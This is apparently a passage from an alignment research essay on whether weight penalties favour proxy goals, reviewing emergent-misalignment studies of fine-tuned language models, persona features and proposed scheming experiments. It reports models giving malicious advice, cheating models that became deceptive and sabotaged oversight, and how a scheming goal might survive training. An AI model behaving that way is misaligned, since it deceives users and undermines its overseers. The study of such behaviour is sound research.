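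This is a reason to care whether a model already represents what its developers intend. If the world model has a strong feature for the intended target, the weight needed to read it doesn't grow with the number of training examples. If the model has to assemble the target from weak features, every hard case can add to the norm, which makes weight decay more likely to favor a proxy that handles the easy cases.

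Shortcuts can also have causes other than the norm. Nagarajan and colleagues copied the typical images in a dataset until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks then relied more on the shortcut, even though copying images doesn't change which classifier has the smallest norm. Early in training, the many typical images increase the shortcut's weight, and gradient descent removes the excess very slowly. In their linear analysis, the shortcut's influence falls in proportion to 1/log(time), so halving its influence after a thousand steps could require training for a million. Finding a proxy in a trained model therefore doesn't show that the proxy needs less weight.

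A classifier can also rely on a shortcut instead of a feature that predicts the label perfectly, if the perfect feature is weak. Puli and colleagues showed this in a simulation where the shortcut was ten times as strong as the perfect feature. The classifier got every training example right by using the shortcut and memorising the noise in the examples where the shortcut failed. On new data, it was right about 90 per cent of the time when the shortcut pointed to the correct label and about 30 per cent when it didn't.

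Their remedy is a loss that rises again once an example's margin is large enough, which pushes all the margins towards the same size. They tried four versions on three datasets and measured accuracy on whichever group of examples each classifier handled worst:

| Task and shortcut | Standard loss | Four new losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour, with gender as the shortcut | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
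| Type of bird, with background as the shortcut | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Toxic comments, with mentions of identity groups as the shortcut | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

The new losses also did better when the researchers chose training settings without knowing which group each example belonged to. Each average comes from only two runs, but the improvement appears on every dataset. A similar loss for an agent would penalise motivation beyond what its task requires, though the researchers didn't test this.

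Strong weight decay sometimes helped too. With the standard loss, accuracy on the worst group in the hair-colour task varied by more than 20 percentage points between settings, and the best run combined a high learning rate with strong decay and stopped early. Puli and colleagues think these settings kept the margins from growing. The smallest-norm argument applies to networks that fit the data completely under little or no decay, so it may overstate how much training favours shortcuts when decay is strong.

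### An experiment with actual goals

None of these networks has a goal in the sense of planning towards an outcome. They classify an input or add two numbers without comparing possible futures. An agent in a small simulated world could provide a more direct test.

Researchers would first train the agent to follow many different instructions, such as fetching a coin or reaching the right-hand wall, so that it learns a world model and a general planner. They would then stop giving instructions and reward it for fetching coins in worlds where the coin is always at that wall. To check that it plans, they could block its usual route or add a locked door. An agent with a goal should find another way to the same target, while one with only fixed habits should get stuck. They could then move the coin away from the wall to see how much each target matters to the agent.

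Before the second stage, the researchers could double the weights that produce the "coin" feature and halve the weights applied to it. In a ReLU network without normalisation, this doubles the feature's amplitude without changing what the agent does, so they could test the effect of amplitude separately from what the agent has learned.

Gradient descent favours strong features even without decay, so the agent should start this stage reading out only the wall feature. The researchers would train one copy with weight decay, one without, and one with a penalty on changes to its weights. If the account of goal drift is right, only the copy with weight decay should come to pursue the coin, and the wall and coin features' shares of the readout should follow their squared amplitudes. Stronger decay should speed up the change without changing the final shares, much as the strength of decay didn't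 affect the final accuracy in ungrokking.

A version of the experiment for scheming would need a longer horizon. The agent could first learn to fetch coins in a supervised room because this opens a later room containing something it prefers to coins. The researchers would then end every episode before the second room and continue training, with weight decay in only some copies. Every so often, they would let a saved copy enter the second room, without training on the result, to see whether it still pursued what was there. If that preference faded just as quickly without decay, the weight penalty couldn't be what removed it.

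## What fine-tuned language models show about the cost of reusing features

A pretrained language model has a world model that a goal can reuse, unlike networks that learn clock addition, which start from random weights. It represents honest advisers, con artists and comic-book villains, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can change which of them its answers resemble.

The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples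 per subject. When a user who needed money asked for ten ideas, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

One explanation is that the model has features for reckless or malicious characters, and that strengthening these is an easy way to produce bad car advice. This explanation combines three claims that can come apart:

- **Reuse:** fine-tuning changes behaviour by amplifying features the model already has.
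- **Small change:** amplifying them takes little weight change.
- **Penalty:** training reuses features because a penalty on the weight norm favours reuse.

A model could reuse a feature through a large weight change. Even without a penalty, training could produce a small change because gradient descent reaches it quickly.

### Limiting the rank of the update

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and adds a trainable adapter to each weight matrix. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of independent directions along which it can act.

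In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a study from the safety organisation FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) proposed that this restriction causes emergent misalignment. An adapter with little capacity can't build many task-specific features, so it amplifies a persona (a character the model can simulate) that would write insecure code. If so, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because an adapter with a very low rank can't learn much at all, while one with a very high rank can learn insecure coding as a separate skill.

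Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. The loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased. Misalignment rose to a peak near rank 50 and then fell, as predicted.

The evidence is weak, though. Only about 2 per cent of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Misalignment was still statistically significant at high ranks, where the restriction should hardly matter. Above rank 192, Cundy had to store the weights at lower precision to fit them in memory, and he could not do a full fine-tuning run for comparison. Models with a lower loss also answered more often in code snippets, which usually got low coherence scores. Only coherent answers could count as misaligned, so this alone might explain some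 of the fall in misalignment at high ranks.

An update's rank also doesn't determine its norm. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of the update's stretching factors, so a rank-1 update with a factor of 10 has a squared norm of 100, while a rank-50 update whose factors are all 0.1 has one of 0.5. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) repeatedly fine-tunes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a scaling factor of 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 64 for the rank-32 adapter. LoRA usually divides this factor by the rank, which would multiply the first adapter by 256 and the second by only 2. The rank-1 set-up comes from earlier work in which it did produce emergent misalignment, so a very low rank doesn't prevent the effect.

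Weight decay also means something different under LoRA. It acts only on the adapter, so it works as a penalty on changes. The adapter is two layers without ReLUs, so the earlier formula for such networks gives the smallest squared norm of its two matrices as

2 × (sum of the update's stretching factors) / (multiplier)

With a multiplier of 1, an update with a single factor of 3 needs an adapter with squared norm 6. An update with nine factors of 1 needs 18, although both updates have the same squared norm, 9. Adapter decay would therefore favour a change that acts along few directions.

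### One direction or many

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into features, to look for the features behind emergent misalignment. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then steered GPT-4o with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations as it wrote.

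Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others were related to sarcasm, satire or fiction. Different training sets activated different combinations of the ten, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of a single feature. In the terms used for goals, the change was diffuse, with one large contributor.

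*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. About a fifth of the hand-picked candidate features could induce misalignment. In the largest model, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. In another model, the three strongest features each produced a different kind of misbehaviour: megalomaniac declarations, rigid rules about gender, and rhetoric about mobilising the masses. How much a feature's activity rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well it could steer the model, so a large rise is poor evidence that a feature is responsible for the misalignment.

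Earlier work had suggested that models trained on different harmful data converge on nearly the same direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this holds for some pairs of training sets and fails for others:

| Training sets compared | Model family | Mean cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
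| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |

The difference affects behaviour too. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent.

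Where the directions do agree, the models may also rely on the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, components that carry information between word positions, by how far each head's fine-tuned output pushed the original model towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.001.

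Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice, the kind of data for which Li and colleagues also found agreement. Similar training sets therefore seem to share a few directions and heads, while emergent misalignment as a whole involves many.

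### Whether the features came first

The reuse claim requires the features to exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the most direct test, conducted by one independent researcher on one 14-billion-parameter model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the description of the speaker. In each of four domains, Nadaf summarised this difference by four directions out of 5,120. The directions from different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

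Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing random directions instead left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that the persona directions were involved, but it doesn't show that using the persona was the way to learn the task with the smallest weight norm, or what a narrow solution would have needed. When the persona was blocked, the model didn't build a dedicated circuit with a larger norm, and its score on the narrow bad-advice task fell from 0.90 to zero. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes answers look aligned lowers it automatically.

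In another version of the experiment, Nadaf left the activations alone and prevented the weights from changing in ways that write along the persona directions. Misalignment barely changed, at 26.6 per cent with the restriction and 26.7 per cent without it. This may be because the pretrained weights already write along those directions whenever they receive the right input, so training only has to change the input, which would still count as reuse.

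*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides weaker, correlational evidence for reuse. It studied six tasks in an artificial world with several domains. The better a model had learned a task beforehand, the further misalignment spread from one domain to the others. The study suggests that well-learned tasks may rely on computations that the domains share.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to a general evil persona. For 12 combinations of model and training set, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models' answers were less misaligned on prompts further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. When they told the original models to be evil, distance had no consistent effect.

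This is compatible with reuse if the new weights connect the persona feature to features of the training prompts. Suppose every training prompt activates the same ten features, and fine-tuning spreads the connection evenly over them, as a squared penalty on changes would favour. If a new prompt activates only three of the ten, the new weights send the persona feature 30 per cent of the input they send on a training prompt. So even when fine-tuning reuses an existing persona feature, the conditions that activate it depend on the training data.

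### How little has to change

Nadaf reports that the persona component makes up only 0.3 per cent of the total weight change in fine-tuning. This isn't the amount of weight change that the persona needed, because subtracting the component didn't reduce misalignment. Nadaf also notes that the weight directions used to define the component overlap with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict.

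In a more relevant measurement, Nadaf found that the loss curves about seven times as sharply along weight directions shared by the updates of three misaligned models as along random directions. A weight change of the same size therefore affects the loss about seven times as much. This fits the idea that heavily used features give a large effect for a small change, although we'd expect any directions that training used to be unusually effective.

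Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and broad misalignment appeared again. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example of bad advice. They concluded that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

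Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured how small a trained update can be. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix *W* to

*W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* describe the existing matrix's strongest directions and how much it stretches vectors along them. The *P* matrices are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. With 13 such numbers, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76 to 91 per cent, and with 120 it reached 95 per cent. Training the model to imitate written solutions reached only 83 and 84 per cent.

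Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Both points fit the reuse claim, but the experiments cover only maths.

Thirteen parameters take up 208 bits, about four times the 50 bits needed for Carlsmith's pointer to one of 2^50 concepts. This makes the result relevant to arguments about the length of a goal's description. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also applies the method to description length, deriving performance guarantees from how far an update can be compressed.

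The weight change can still be large. Suppose each *P* has four entries of size 1, the existing stretching factors are all 10, and training sets every *v* to 0.1, with one *v* acting on each matrix. Each matrix then changes by a squared norm of 4. A model with 28 blocks of seven matrices has 196 matrices, so the full change has a squared norm of 784. The squares of the 13 trained numbers add up to 0.13. A decay penalty on those numbers would therefore be close to zero, while the same penalty on the full weight change would be thousands of times as large.

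### Whether a norm penalty is responsible

None of these studies compares fine-tuning runs that differ only in the strength of weight decay, but decay has little effect in runs this short. Over the 397 steps of Haseeb and Tahir's medical run, at a learning rate of 0.00001, even a decay strength of 0.1 would have shrunk each adapter weight by at most 0.04 per cent. Vetter and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for about 340 steps, so the same decay strength would have shrunk each weight by at most about 0.3 per cent.

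A more plausible cause is that the weights don't have time to move far. An Adam-type optimiser moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so in 397 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, no weight can move by much more than 0.004. Training therefore has to rely on changes that have a large effect for their size, such as amplifying a strong existing feature. Gradient descent's bias towards existing features, which Lippl and Lindsey derived without a penalty, would have a similar effect.

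However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports evidence against both this explanation and Cundy's. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. Under either explanation, the lower rate should have made the models more dependent on the persona, because it lets the weights move even less. Models also mastered the task before they became misaligned, and stopping early usually avoided the misalignment, so they apparently did not need the persona to learn the task.

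The late start has at least two possible explanations. Training may continue to strengthen everything that lowers the loss, including the persona, long after the task is learned. Or the persona may be a more efficient solution that takes over slowly, as the general circuit does in grokking. If the second explanation is right and weight decay drives the takeover, the norm of the update should fall as misalignment rises. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, whereas Vetter and colleagues produced it in all four of their much smaller models using different data.

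The studies bear on the other two claims as follows:

| Study | Do existing features do the work? | Is the weight change small? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cundy | Weak, indirect support | Varies rank, not size |
| Wang and colleagues | Good support from steering | A hint, since a bare reward is enough |
| Vetter and colleagues | Good support, in four models | No evidence |
| Nadaf | Strongest support, in one model | Some support from the curvature of the loss |
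| Haseeb and Tahir | Support for shared heads | No evidence |
| Li and colleagues | Support, but which features depends on the data | No evidence |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | Weak support from a correlation | No evidence |
| Morris and colleagues | Plausible, for maths | Few parameters, but possibly a large norm |
| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | No direct evidence | Mixed: less movement meant less misalignment |

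### What pretraining makes cheap

A norm penalty could still matter indirectly. Pretraining lasts far longer than these fine-tuning runs, and if weight decay during pretraining helps determine how strong each feature is, it also affects what fine-tuning can later do with small weight changes. The pretraining text should have a similar effect, because it determines which features the model uses heavily.

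Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in such text. Each model then answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to itself. For some of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of training documents about similar situations. The table gives how often each model chose the misaligned action:

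| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Part of the difference remained after both models went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with extra documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

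These results fit the idea that pretraining lowers the weight penalty for adopting some aims, but Tice and colleagues measured the models' choices, not their weights. After post-training, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the model pretrained on ordinary text. The simplest version of the idea predicts the opposite, because those documents should have lowered the penalty for a misaligned aim. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The readout formula supports the same conclusion. The penalty is (*g*/*a*)² whether the goal is drawn to a feature or repelled by it, so a strong feature for "misaligned AI" would lower the penalty for avoiding misalignment as well as for pursuing it.

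Having a misalignment feature also isn't enough to make a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates their misalignment features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. To predict a story about a villain, a model needs to represent villainy, but its answers to users don't have to depend on that representation. Training on answers provides a gradient toward making them depend on it.

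### From a persona to a scheming goal

A persona is a way of behaving, and a model can imitate a villain without having a goal beyond the current answer. Emergently misaligned models are also poor examples of schemers because they reveal their misalignment.

The result closest to scheming in these studies comes from models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real programming tasks. The models scored zero on the main misalignment test, but they became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, and the toxic persona feature was more active in them. Training can therefore strengthen such a feature without making the model openly malicious, though this result doesn't show that the models had a long-term goal.

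Vetter and colleagues found that most of the features that induce misalignment involve pursuing power and control and treating ethical limits as obstacles. If a scheming goal can use features like these, it doesn't need a dedicated circuit to represent its target. It would still need a connection to a planner that weighs distant outcomes, and none of these experiments measures how much weight that connection takes. Li and colleagues found that emergent misalignment fades with distance from the training data. A long-term goal has to guide a model in situations unlike its training, so this fading is a reason to doubt that emergent misalignment creates such a connection.

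Wang and colleagues also reversed emergent misalignment with little training. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. But both worked because the persona made wrong predictions on the new examples. Training on such examples would put little pressure on the goal of a schemer that already answers them correctly.

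Removing the features themselves seems harder. Nadaf edited the persona directions out of a model's weights, then tested how strong a push to the activations it took to bring the misalignment back. The edited model needed no stronger a push than the original, and about 97 per cent of the persona's representation remained in the directions the edit was meant to clear. Weight decay is unlikely to clear such features either, because predicting text maintains them. At most, it can remove the connection between them and the model's own aims.
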